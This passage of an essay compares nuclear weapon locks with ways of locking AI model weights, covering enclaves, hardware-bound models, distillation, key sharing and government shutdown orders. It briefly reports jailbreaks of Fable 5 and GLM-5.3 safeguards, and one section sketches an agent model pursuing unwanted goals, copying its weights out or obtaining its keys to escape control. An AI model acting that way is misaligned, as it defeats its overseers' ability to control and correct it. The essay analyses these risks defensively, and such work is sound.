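The module would keep the weights in memory that engineers can write to only once. Questions, answers and intermediate results would go in a separate area, and fixed connections between the two would keep the weights from leaking across. The chip would have no general instruction for copying data. A separate monitor would check the chip's operations and raise an alarm if any weren't permitted.

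Building a secure weight module would be more like redesigning a bomb so that nobody could remove a working part than like adding a PAL, which locks the bomb without changing its design.

Even if the module worked perfectly, someone could train a copy of the model on its answers. A locked bomb doesn't have this problem because it gives no answers. Gekker and colleagues suggest limiting how much each of the model's answers reveals, adding small random changes and watching for suspicious patterns of questions. They compare the problem with hardware security modules, the sealed devices that banks and others use to protect encryption keys. Decades of research have shown which operations those devices can perform without revealing their keys, but AI has no equivalent body of research.

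Someone also has to control the module's keys. The company that makes the hardware does this by default for present enclaves, but Gekker and colleagues think secure weight modules may need another arrangement. They also want the module to reduce performance by less than about 10 per cent. Asad and Grunseid's results suggest that enclaves already reduce it by less than that when a model answers questions, so developers may want the module only for models that are dangerous or valuable enough to attract a foreign intelligence service.

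### Models that need a particular chip

Researchers have also tried building the lock into the model itself, so that the weights are of little use on the wrong hardware even without a sealed device. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) tests several of these locks and divides them into soft and hard locks.

A soft lock makes the model slow or inaccurate on the wrong chip. One version uses pruning, which removes some of a model's weights to save work. Some chips run pruned models much more efficiently than others. Clifford and colleagues trained a model to do well at an authorised level of pruning, *p*₁, and badly at another level, *p*₂, by minimising

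*L*(*p*₁) + λ(ε − *L*(*p*₂))².

Here *L* is the model's error. The first term rewards accuracy at the authorised level. The second pushes the error at the other level towards a deliberately bad target, ε, and λ sets the weight of this term. Someone without a chip that runs the authorised version efficiently has to accept a slower model or a less accurate one.

A hard lock scrambles the weights using a physical property of the chip as the key. One version counts how many clock cycles a chip takes to do a series of additions. The result has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values, and identifies a type of chip, not an individual one. Two Nvidia products with the same underlying design, the RTX 3090 and RTX A6000, gave the same result.

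A million values is about as many as a six-digit code has. If each guess took a second to test, one computer could test them all in about 12 days, and a hundred computers could in about three hours. Clifford and colleagues rate the cost of breaking this lock as high, but suggest combining several properties to make guessing harder. They rate another version, based on tiny manufacturing differences between memory cells, as infeasible to break without the authorised chip. Those differences provide enough randomness for ordinary encryption.

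In tests, the locks added small to moderate overhead and made models much harder to use on other hardware. Clifford and colleagues warn that none of the methods provides security on its own, and that a knowledgeable attacker with enough effort and access could get round them. They also assume that the attacker doesn't have the authorised chip, so the locks would help if a model file leaked but not if someone stole the whole machine.

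Another weakness, which locked bombs don't share, is that a thief may be able to retrain a stolen model to work without its lock. In an earlier scheme, from 2020, Chakraborty and colleagues trained models with a secret key that reversed the sign of some internal calculations. In tests on small image classifiers, accuracy fell by 70 to 80 per cent with the wrong key, but an attacker with a small part of the original training data could restore much of it. Clifford and colleagues estimated that removing their soft locks would take roughly as much work as fine-tuning, a limited amount of further training.

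Later designs are meant to make the lock more practical. *LLA* (2025) locks a model after training by shuffling values inside it. A small circuit added to the accelerator then uses the key to put them back in order. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) changes selected weights and stores the originals as the key. In its tests, an image classifier without the key did no better than random guessing, and developers could update the model without replacing the lock.

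*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* argues that such locks complement enclaves, because an enclave can't protect a model that has left it. That is a good reason to use both. But a lock that leaves most of the weights readable lets a thief try to repair the model, which full encryption does not. Such a lock is therefore better as a second barrier than as a replacement.

### What happens when someone tampers

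A nuclear weapon has to damage itself to stop someone who tampers with it, but a chip can erase a key and leave the weights encrypted. The company can load another copy elsewhere. In the design for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, sensors in the tamper-proof casing would wipe the chip's secrets and could permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

Ansari reviewed this casing along with 19 other ways to govern AI hardware and rates it as still needing research and development. The casing's designers are confident that some version is feasible, but think reaching a high standard of physical security could take several years.

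A false alarm would also be less disruptive than it is with a bomb, which has to go back to the factory afterwards. A data centre that loses one accelerator can usually move the work to another. Chip designers can therefore use more sensitive sensors, unless a single fault, such as a power failure, could trigger the response in thousands of chips at once.

A weapon's protective skin can enclose everything important, but an ordinary server's main memory is outside the processor. The devices used in the 2025 attacks tapped the connection between the two, so a sensor inside the processor's casing would have detected nothing. *Tessera* (2026), a design for small AI chips outside data centres, keeps the weights encrypted in main memory and decrypts them only inside the chip. The key goes straight from the enclave to the decryption circuit, so tapping the memory yields only scrambled data.

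Gekker and colleagues want the secure weight module to go beyond FIPS 140-3, the American government's standard for devices that protect encryption keys, because that standard was not explicitly designed to resist attacks by foreign states. The module would need a hardened case, sensors that detect intrusion, automatic erasure of its secrets, and protection against attackers who measure its power use or radio emissions. Nobody can yet compare it with a nuclear lock, because no module exists to test and the results of tests on the weapons are secret.

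Ansari argues that chips used to verify a treaty don't have to be tamper-proof, as long as they reliably show that someone has tampered with them. This makes sense for a treaty, because inspectors can respond to evidence of tampering. Such evidence is much less helpful for keeping weights secret, because it can't undo any copying that has already happened.

### What is in use in late 2026

Companies can already rent servers with enclaves. Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to make confidential computing routine for AI models. Google DeepMind's safety framework also calls for its use with the riskiest models. But Gekker and colleagues see a substantial gap between demonstrations and working systems. Companies still have trouble managing keys at scale and investigating faults inside enclaves they can't see into. Most work so far protects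 models while they answer questions, although the weights are just as valuable during training.

The tamper responses that would make a chip more like a late nuclear lock are further from being ready. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates of 18 months to four years to develop protection against attacks by states, and expect a complete secure weight module to take several years. Ansari cites a similar development time for locks on AI chips in general, and another four years before enough of the chips are in use. If work began at the end of 2026 and kept to that schedule, such chips would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

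## Where does the comparison between a weapon and a model fail?

The comparison fails mainly because a nuclear weapon is an object and a model is information. Someone who gets past the lock on a stolen bomb has only that bomb, but someone who gets a readable copy of a model's weights can make any number of copies at almost no cost, as can everyone who receives one.

### One leak is enough

Suppose that a company runs its model at 50 sites, and that each site has a 1 per cent chance per year of leaking readable weights. If the sites are independent, the chance of at least one leak in a year is

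1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.395,

or a little over 39 per cent. Over five years it is about 92 per cent. To bring the company's total risk down to 1 per cent a year, each site would have to cut its own risk to about 1 in 5,000.

The same arithmetic applies to 50 weapon depots, but the consequences differ. If each depot has a 1 per cent chance per year of losing a bomb, the government should expect to lose one every two years. That would be a terrible record, but each theft would give the thieves only one more bomb. The first leak of a model does nearly all the damage, however well the other 49 sites guard their copies.

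Separate codes don't do much to protect a model either. An army can limit the damage from a leaked code by giving different weapons different codes. A company could encrypt each site's file with a different key, but every file contains the same model, so a thief needs only one file and its key.

The sites probably aren't independent, because they are likely to use the same chips and software and so share the same flaws. This matters less for a model than for an arsenal, because 50 simultaneous leaks of a model are hardly worse than one, while losing 50 bombs at once is much worse than losing one. If the sites always leaked together or not at all, the yearly chance of a leak would be only 1 per cent. But attackers would work harder to find a flaw that opened every site.

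Supporters of locks can reply that a model needs one because it can be copied. A stolen file is harmless if it is encrypted and the key is safe. If encryption made 19 out of 20 leaks useless, the yearly chance of a damaging leak in the example would fall from about 39 per cent to about 2.5 per cent.

They can also point out that although copying a model is free, a thief who wants to run a large one for many users needs a lot of expensive chips. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) proposes that governments put safeguards in the chips that run models, including attestation and secure enclaves. Gomes argues that no single country can contain open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because digital files spread too easily. However, older chips lack these safeguards, and people can already run compressed versions of some models on ordinary computers.

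### Open all day

A nuclear weapon can stay locked for its whole life, because the order to use it may never come. But a commercial model answers questions day and night, and the chips running it need readable weights. A company running the model at 50 sites gives attackers 438,000 site-hours a year to find those weights.

Nuclear weapons were not always kept locked until use, since crews opened the locks on bombs aboard alert bombers. Whoever has an unlocked bomb can use it, while customers of a model unlocked inside an enclave can use it but not copy it, as long as the enclave works. A company can therefore sell continuous access to a model and still protect the weights, although current enclaves may fail against someone with physical access to the machine.

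Constant use also makes some faults easier to notice. The safety device in the first Polaris warheads could go bad in storage without anyone noticing. If a model's key server fails, customers complain within minutes, so the company can learn fairly quickly whether its lock interferes with normal use. It is harder to tell whether the lock keeps thieves out, because a thief can copy the model and leave the original in place.

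Some models also have far fewer users. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find software flaws and build complete attacks that exploit them, and gave it only to selected defenders. A company could keep such a model encrypted between jobs, which would make it more like a weapon stored in a depot.

### What a self-destructing copy achieves

When a late-model nuclear weapon ruins itself, the thief loses the only weapon he has, but if a chip erases its key, he can try again with another copy of the model on another chip.

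Companies sell AI chips, so a well-funded attacker can buy several of the same type and break them while learning how to defeat the lock. Nobody can buy spare nuclear bombs to practise on, and a mistake with a stolen one may destroy it.

Open sale also helps defenders, because it lets outsiders test the hardware, which they can't do with nuclear locks. Independent researchers discovered the recent attacks on enclaves because they could buy the hardware, and companies now know not to rely on enclaves alone when an intruder might reach the machine.

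A company can also make every file encrypted with a particular key useless, including stolen copies, by erasing every copy of that key. A government has no equivalent way to disable all its missing bombs. However, erasing the key does not affect copies that someone has already decrypted, and the company could lose a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars. If it keeps a spare key to avoid this, a thief can look for the spare. Erasing keys therefore makes most sense in an emergency, like burning the code documents at an air base that is about to be captured.

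### Imitation without theft

Rebuilding a warhead is expensive because a thief would need plutonium or enriched uranium as well as the design, whereas someone who wants a model's abilities may not need its weights.

One alternative is distillation, training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission. They allegedly had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

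That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily exceed. The limited-try feature on a nuclear weapon works because the lock can detect a wrong code. A question from someone copying a model may look the same as a question from anyone else, so Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of variations on the same request. But the companies adapt. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

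The campaigns have since grown. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies concluded that distillation made developing a leading model much faster and cheaper, and advised American companies to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers.

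Training a model to imitate another model's answers, known as distillation, is still less useful than stealing the model. The imitator learns only what it can infer from the answers, and it needs chips and engineers to train its own model. Anthropic argues that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips, so export controls can limit it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in attributing its rivals' progress to copying, but the agencies' advisory supports much of its account.

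A thief could also download an open-weight model instead. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far these models trail the best proprietary ones by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used a different index in May and found an average lag of four months since January, compared with its earlier estimate of three months.

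A company can distil a closed model and publish the resulting weights, which gives everyone some of the abilities that a lock on the original was supposed to protect. According to the American agencies, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Overall scores may make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are in the areas that matter most for security. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that the best open-weight model was four to seven months behind on cyber skills, compared with six to ten months for earlier models. In October, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2, then probably the most cyber-capable open-weight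 model, was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of eight to ten months on tests with private questions, but only four to six months on public tests. Developers may tune their models to do well on public questions. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached a given score earlier with unreleased models. Someone who stole an unreleased model could therefore gain a longer lead than these comparisons suggest.

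A lead of a few months can be valuable. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it expected other models to catch up and wanted to give defenders a head start. Defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI could also build complete attacks. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. Fasano and colleagues work with Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but CAISI had also published an assessment of the model's cyber abilities.

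No lock on Mythos Preview could have stopped another company from building GLM-5.3. But if someone had stolen and published the weights of Mythos Preview in April, attackers would have had a similar tool about five months earlier. A lock on a model can therefore delay unauthorised use, as officials say a permissive action link does. Soldiers can end the danger from a stolen bomb by recovering it during the delay, but the abilities of a locked model will probably spread anyway, and defenders have to be ready when they do.

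A lock on a model may not have to last for decades, as a lock on a bomb may. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that even the oldest nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of an AI model depends on how good it is. After a year, when better models are available to everyone, the lock may have served most of its commercial purpose. A lock meant to prevent misuse may be needed for longer, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become harmless when a better one comes out.

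### People who have permission, and the model itself

Neither kind of lock prevents misuse by an authorised user. A permissive action link opens even if the president's order is reckless, and a key server unlocks a model on approved hardware whatever customers plan to ask it. But very few people can order the use of a nuclear weapon, whereas a commercial model may have millions of users.

Some of those users can also customise the model. Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues weakened the safeguards of an OpenAI model with only ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. They used OpenAI's own customisation service and never had the weights, so a lock on the weights would not have stopped them.

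Still, a lock helps a company keep its other safeguards in place. As long as the weights stay on machines it controls, the company can watch for suspicious requests, close accounts and fix weaknesses. It can do none of this with a readable copy that someone else holds.

Unlike a bomb, a model could also act against its holder's wishes. Companies increasingly let models work as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and use other software along the way. If an agent pursued a goal that its holder did not want, the lock would not stop it, because the model would already be running on an approved chip with a valid key. Attestation would confirm that the right model was running, but not what it was trying to do.

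An agent of this kind is more like a member of a missile crew than the missile itself. A company can require a person to approve the agent's most important actions, much as the Air Force normally required several officers to act together, and it can use separate software to monitor the agent. An enclave might make monitoring harder by hiding the model's activity from the people who run the machine, so the enclave's designers would need to put the monitoring software inside it.

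A lock could help if the model tried to escape by copying its encrypted file to an outside computer, because the copy couldn't run there without the key. But the lock wouldn't help if the model could also get the key, for instance because the company let it maintain the key server. And a model that didn't escape could still cause harm through the tools and accounts it had permission to use.

### Where a model is easier to protect

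An encrypted model that nobody is using is easier to protect than a bomb in a bunker, because its lock doesn't depend on hardware buried inside the device. A company can keep the encrypted model on an ordinary disk or send it over a public network, as long as it guards the key.

Encryption also avoids the conflict between security and safety that troubled weapon designers, because encrypting a file can't make an accidental explosion more likely. The company can test the whole process as often as it likes by decrypting the model and checking that it works.

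This makes encryption well suited to backups, retired models and new models that are waiting for approval. It also suggests a way to reduce the risk in the 50-site example. Only the sites that run the model need readable weights. If the company kept encrypted copies at 48 sites and ran the model at two, the yearly chance of a leak would be

1 − 0.99^2 ≈ 2 per cent,

assuming that the keys were safe. The company would have to accept slower service for distant customers and a greater risk that a failure at one site would interrupt its business.

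### Can such different cases teach anything?

Some critics think nuclear weapons are a bad guide to AI. A commentary in AI Frontiers rejects the comparison because AI is useful throughout the economy, needs no scarce ingredient comparable to plutonium, and gains value gradually as its performance improves. Chips are the closest thing to a scarce ingredient, but smugglers have already moved many of them past export controls, and other countries may learn to make their own. The commentary warns that the nuclear comparison leads governments to expect more control over the spread of models than they can have.

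Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, collects further objections that AI is hard to detect because it is digital, that private groups do much of the research, that experts disagree about the risks and that the technology changes quickly. More than 60 specialists who discussed the analogy at a meeting in Washington in February 2026 found it "informative and incomplete", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Some objected to the habit in Washington of treating the Manhattan Project, the government programme that built the first atomic bombs, as a model for AI, because most AI development now happens outside government.

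Many of these objections concern proposals for treaties and inspections, especially an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. They have less force against locking a model. A company can encrypt its weights without waiting for governments to agree about the dangers of AI, and the encryption works whether or not chips are scarce. But AI Frontiers also observes that people can copy technical knowledge indefinitely and that companies profit from making their models widely available, and both points apply directly to locked models.

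Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, and argues that much of their value doesn't depend on the two technologies being alike. Nuclear history provides concepts, such as deterrence, for describing a problem, and it also provides warnings. In the 1940s the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead. A plan that locks in one country's lead in AI might fail for the same reason. Ambitious proposals are also easier to discuss today because leaders once seriously considered the Baruch Plan.

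On this view, finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is a useful result. Hatz notes that Sastry and colleagues, who proposed controlling AI through computing power, acknowledged that releasing a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. They borrowed only the general idea of controlling a necessary ingredient.

The distinction between custody and use control applies to models as well as weapons, despite their differences, because a company can lose an encrypted file without losing control of the model.

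Hatz's review can't show how often the comparison helps. She included only works that drew on nuclear history and made recommendations for AI, so work by a writer who looked at the history and found nothing useful was unlikely to qualify. Her argument also makes it hard for an analogy to fail, because she counts both similarities and differences as lessons.

A stricter test is whether the nuclear case reveals something that people would otherwise have missed. The ease of copying a model fails this test because people already know that files are easy to copy. General Lemnitzer's warning about destroyed headquarters does better, because a designer who thinks mainly about thieves might easily forget to ask what happens to a model's legitimate users when the people who hold the key can't be reached.

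## Who would hold the keys to a locked model, and would it stay locked?

Whoever holds the key to a locked AI model faces the same trade-off that Cotter described for nuclear codes. The key may leak if too many people have it and may be lost if too few do. The main candidates to hold it are the company that developed the model, a government, and an outside body that grants keys.

### The developer

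The developer is the natural key-holder if the lock is only meant to stop thieves. It knows which machines should be running its model, and it loses the most if someone steals the weights. But the developer can open the lock whenever it likes, so the lock doesn't stop it from misusing the model or releasing it too early. An employee or intruder who gains control of the key server can also open the lock at will.

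Customers also have to rely on the developer to keep renewing their keys. A hospital might run an encrypted copy of a model on its own computers and renew the key every few months. If the developer goes bankrupt or retires the model, the hospital's copy stops working when the current key expires.

A developer also has a reason to keep the lock easy to open, because it loses money every minute its model is unavailable, while a theft may go unnoticed for months. Strategic Air Command had a similar bias towards availability. Its Minuteman crews needed no code from outside to launch until 1977, whatever the eight zeros were.

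### A government

A government could use the key to stop a reckless company from releasing a dangerous model. But it could also use the key to punish a company it dislikes or to cut off foreigners, and it might act on poor technical evidence. An American order in June 2026 raised all of these worries.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for cyberdefence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 pm on 12 June to suspend access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees and foreigners living in the United States. The order gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic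 Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

The order was about foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code. The company had an obvious interest in making the problem look small, but the government did not publish its own evidence for comparison.

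The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the two weeks of work as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. It was still unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the concern about foreign nationals, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). In the same period, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers at the government's request.

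Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis for the order. The Act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence, and the department has often done this to restrict chip sales to China. But an order covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. Some people suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. Outsiders could not check this because the order and its reasons were secret.

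Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power, but it wanted a law that set out a fair and transparent process for blocking unsafe models. It complained that this order had followed no such process.

The government didn't need an encryption key for any of this, because customers reached the models through Anthropic or a few cloud companies, and an order to one company was enough. A developer that alone holds a key is in the same position, because its government can order it to use or withhold the key.

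### An oversight body

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that an outside body, rather than the developer, decide whether to unlock a model, granting the key after assessing the risks. It estimates that the necessary hardware needs one to five years of research. It also suggests watching for models that known developers release without permission. Such a release would prove a violation, but the weights might already be public by then.

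An oversight body can fail by acting too slowly, giving in to the companies it supervises, or letting one member block everyone else. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) analyses these problems for a related scheme in which several states would sign the rules that AI chips enforce.

In the basic design, every state has to sign a new rule. This protects each state from rules aimed at it, but it also lets the state most willing to take risks block any new restriction. Model locking would have the opposite bias, because a model stays locked until the body approves its release. If approval had to be unanimous, the most cautious member or a hostile one could block any release.

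Aarne and Petrie would also make each set of rules expire, perhaps after three months, so that nobody could keep using an old version. But a state could then threaten to shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign the next version. This would be especially dangerous if the state had secretly found a way around the lock on its own chips, since it could disable its rivals' computers while its own kept running. To address this, they would let a majority extend the existing rules when the members can't agree on new ones.

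Requiring only a few signatures for an extension creates another opportunity to cheat, because some states could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for their own data centres. Requiring more signatures makes this harder but brings back the risk of a shutdown. With only three members, any two could coerce the third. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each member's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs, which might prevent two conflicting approvals, but they leave the details to further research.

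### Five holders and one key

A group of five can share a key so that any three members can unlock the model together. In a simplified version of one method, the key is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each member gets a different point on the curve. Any three points determine the parabola, so three members can find the key, but two points fit infinitely many parabolas and reveal nothing about the key. The members should combine their points inside a secure enclave, because anyone who sees the reconstructed key can then unlock the model alone.

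Suppose that each of five holders is reachable with probability 0.9 when someone needs the key. Each is also compromised with probability 0.05, meaning that an attacker can use its share. If the holders are independent, the chance of reaching at least three is

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.991.

The first term covers the ten ways in which exactly three holders can be reachable, the second covers the five ways in which four can be, and the last covers all five. The chance that an attacker has at least three shares is

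10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012.

Changing the number of approvals gives very different results:

| Approvals needed | Chance that enough holders are reachable | Chance that an attacker can unlock the model |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.999% | 22.6% |
| Two | 99.95% | 2.3% |
| Three | 99.1% | 0.12% |
| Four | 91.9% | 0.003% |
| All five | 59% | 0.00003% |

Requiring approval from three of the five holders looks like a good compromise. Compared with relying on a single holder, who would be reachable 90 per cent of the time, the owner would be more likely to get the key and an attacker about forty times less likely. Requiring all five would almost eliminate the risk of theft, but the owner would fail to get the key about two times in five.

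The table also applies to holders who abuse their power to refuse. If each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing without good reason, and all five must approve, the chance that at least one blocks a legitimate user is 22.6 per cent. If any one approval is enough, a user is blocked only if all five refuse, which is extremely unlikely. Requiring only one approval is therefore the best rule for protecting users from being cut off, but the worst for keeping out thieves.

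Aarne and Petrie propose that a licence from any one of several major states should be enough to operate a chip, so those states would all have to agree before they could disable anyone's chips. This rule makes sense if the main fear is that a government will abuse the power to disable chips. It works badly for a lock meant to prevent theft, because an attacker would only have to compromise the least secure key holder.

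### Why the holders are not independent

The five holders would probably use similar equipment to protect their shares. If there is a 1 per cent chance of a flaw that exposes all five shares at once, the chance that an attacker can unlock the model under the three-approval rule rises from 0.12 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. Adding more holders with the same equipment would not reduce the risk from a shared flaw. If a network failure cuts off all five holders 2 per cent of the time, the chance of reaching at least three falls from 99.1 per cent to about 97.2 per cent.

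Emergencies make such failures more likely. A large cyberattack could cut off several keyholders just when defenders most need a locked model. Lemnitzer had a similar fear, that an explosion at a headquarters would leave his forces without codes.

Holders may also answer to the same authority. If three of the five are in the United States, and American law lets the government give them orders, the US government can unlock the model on its own. It can also keep the model locked, because the other two holders can't supply the three approvals needed. The June 2026 order makes this a practical concern. Spreading the holders across countries reduces the problem if their governments don't usually act together.

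### Leaving the key loaded

Even a well-designed group of key-holders is useless if the operators bypass it. American bomber crews unlocked their weapons when they went on alert, and a company could do something similar by storing the key on every machine that runs its model.

A company would have good commercial reasons to require fewer approvals or to store the key. If the probabilities in the table describe the share of time that enough holders are reachable, the three-approval rule leaves a company without access to the key for about 75 hours a year. Machines already running would continue, but any that restarted during those hours would stay idle. Requiring only one approval would reduce the time without access to about five minutes a year, and a stored key would eliminate it.

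The number of requests is another problem. If 1,000 machines each restart once a month, the holders would get about 33 requests a day, which requires about 100 approvals under the three-approval rule. People who approve that many routine requests soon stop reading them. The company would probably automate the approvals, which is reasonable if the software checks each machine carefully, but an attacker who can fool the software would then not have to persuade any of the holders.

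A better system might automate restarts on machines that the key holders have already approved, and require their approval only for a new data centre, a new model or a change to the rules. The holders would then make only a few decisions, which would deserve their attention.

Military pressure could be harder to resist, because a government in an arms race may think that a rival is about to unlock its own models. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask whether two rival powers would keep an agreement to limit AI. Keeping it is worth 1 to each side, while losing a race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If winning is worth *W*, an uncontrolled race has a probability *d* of ending in catastrophe, and a government that cheats first wins the surviving cases with probability *p*, then cheating is worth

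*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p*.

The government does better by keeping the agreement if this is less than 1. With *W* = 1.5 and *d* = 0.1, it does better by cheating only if it believes that cheating first gives it more than a 74 per cent chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, that threshold falls to 56 per cent. Aarne and Petrie think that quick detection would keep *p* close to one half, because the other side would respond before the cheat had built much of a lead. A hidden stock of unlocked models would work against this, so the agreement depends on whether such stocks can be found.

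### Checking that the lock is locked

Changing the key regularly can help find stored keys. The company encrypts the model again, and every machine has to request the new key. A machine that keeps answering questions without requesting it must be using an old copy of the model. The Air Force's annual code change is a nuclear precedent. Short licences have a similar effect.

Auditors can also compare the machines' restart records with the key server's records. If machines restarted 1,000 times in a month but the server released only 50 keys, something else supplied the other 950. The operator could falsify its own records, so the auditors would need records from the chips or the key server that the operator can't alter.

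Drills are harder to fake. An auditor could choose a machine without warning, set the key server to refuse it, and restart it. If the model loads anyway, the machine has a stored key. The same test would have exposed the Minuteman arrangement before 1977. A second drill would disconnect two of the five key holders and time how long the other three take to unlock a machine. This tests whether the model will be available in an emergency.

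Auditors don't have to test every machine. If 5 per cent of a large fleet have stored keys, a random test of 60 machines will find at least one with probability

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95 per cent.

Such an audit works only if the operator doesn't know which machines the auditors will test, or when. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticises an American bill on chip smuggling for allowing predictable inspections. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 counts "periodic" inspections as an acceptable security measure, and an operator who knows the date can move the evidence beforehand. Deleting a stored key before an inspection would be even easier than moving a chip.

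These checks can show whether the lock is in use at known sites, which is roughly what an inspector of nuclear weapons could have established too. They can't find a readable copy that someone has already taken to a computer the auditors don't know about.

### A lock is also a switch

Whoever can withhold the key can turn the model off. Chip makers object strongly to giving anyone this power over their products. In August 2025 Nvidia, the largest of them, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argues that a remote switch would help hackers and compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Nvidia's chips are also in medical scanners and air traffic systems, where a mistaken shutdown could kill people.

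Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper chip, an American encryption device introduced in 1993. The government would have had access to copies of its keys, but researchers found serious flaws and users didn't trust it. The comparison is only partly fair, because Clipper would have let officials read people's messages, while the holder of a locked model's key doesn't necessarily see what users ask it. But a central store of keys is an attractive target in both cases.

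Foreign buyers have their own reasons to be suspicious. PC Gamer reported that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 over possible back doors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips*, the regulator demanded documents about a back door it said existed. Nvidia denied it, but the supplier's word couldn't settle the matter, as with Pakistan and the American nuclear locks.

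The June 2026 order gave foreign customers a more concrete reason to worry. In *The Kill Switch Was the Preview*, the technology entrepreneur Carlos Granier compares a hosted model to a tap that the state can order a company to close, whereas nobody can recall a downloaded file. If the weights were locked, the state could order a company to cut off downloaded models too. Granier accepts that advanced models can be dangerous, but he would regulate harmful uses instead of the file, so that users can always leave a supplier they don't trust.

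Gomes makes a related argument that people in poorer countries may turn to unsupervised alternatives if suppliers restrict both their AI services and downloadable models. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs, so many governments depend on foreign companies or on models they can download. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

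Supporters reply that most current American proposals don't include a switch to disable chips. Reuters reported in May 2025 that Representative Bill Foster planned a bill to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up, but the Chip Security Act, which he cosponsors, is about locating chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft bill prohibits any feature that could disable a chip without due process.

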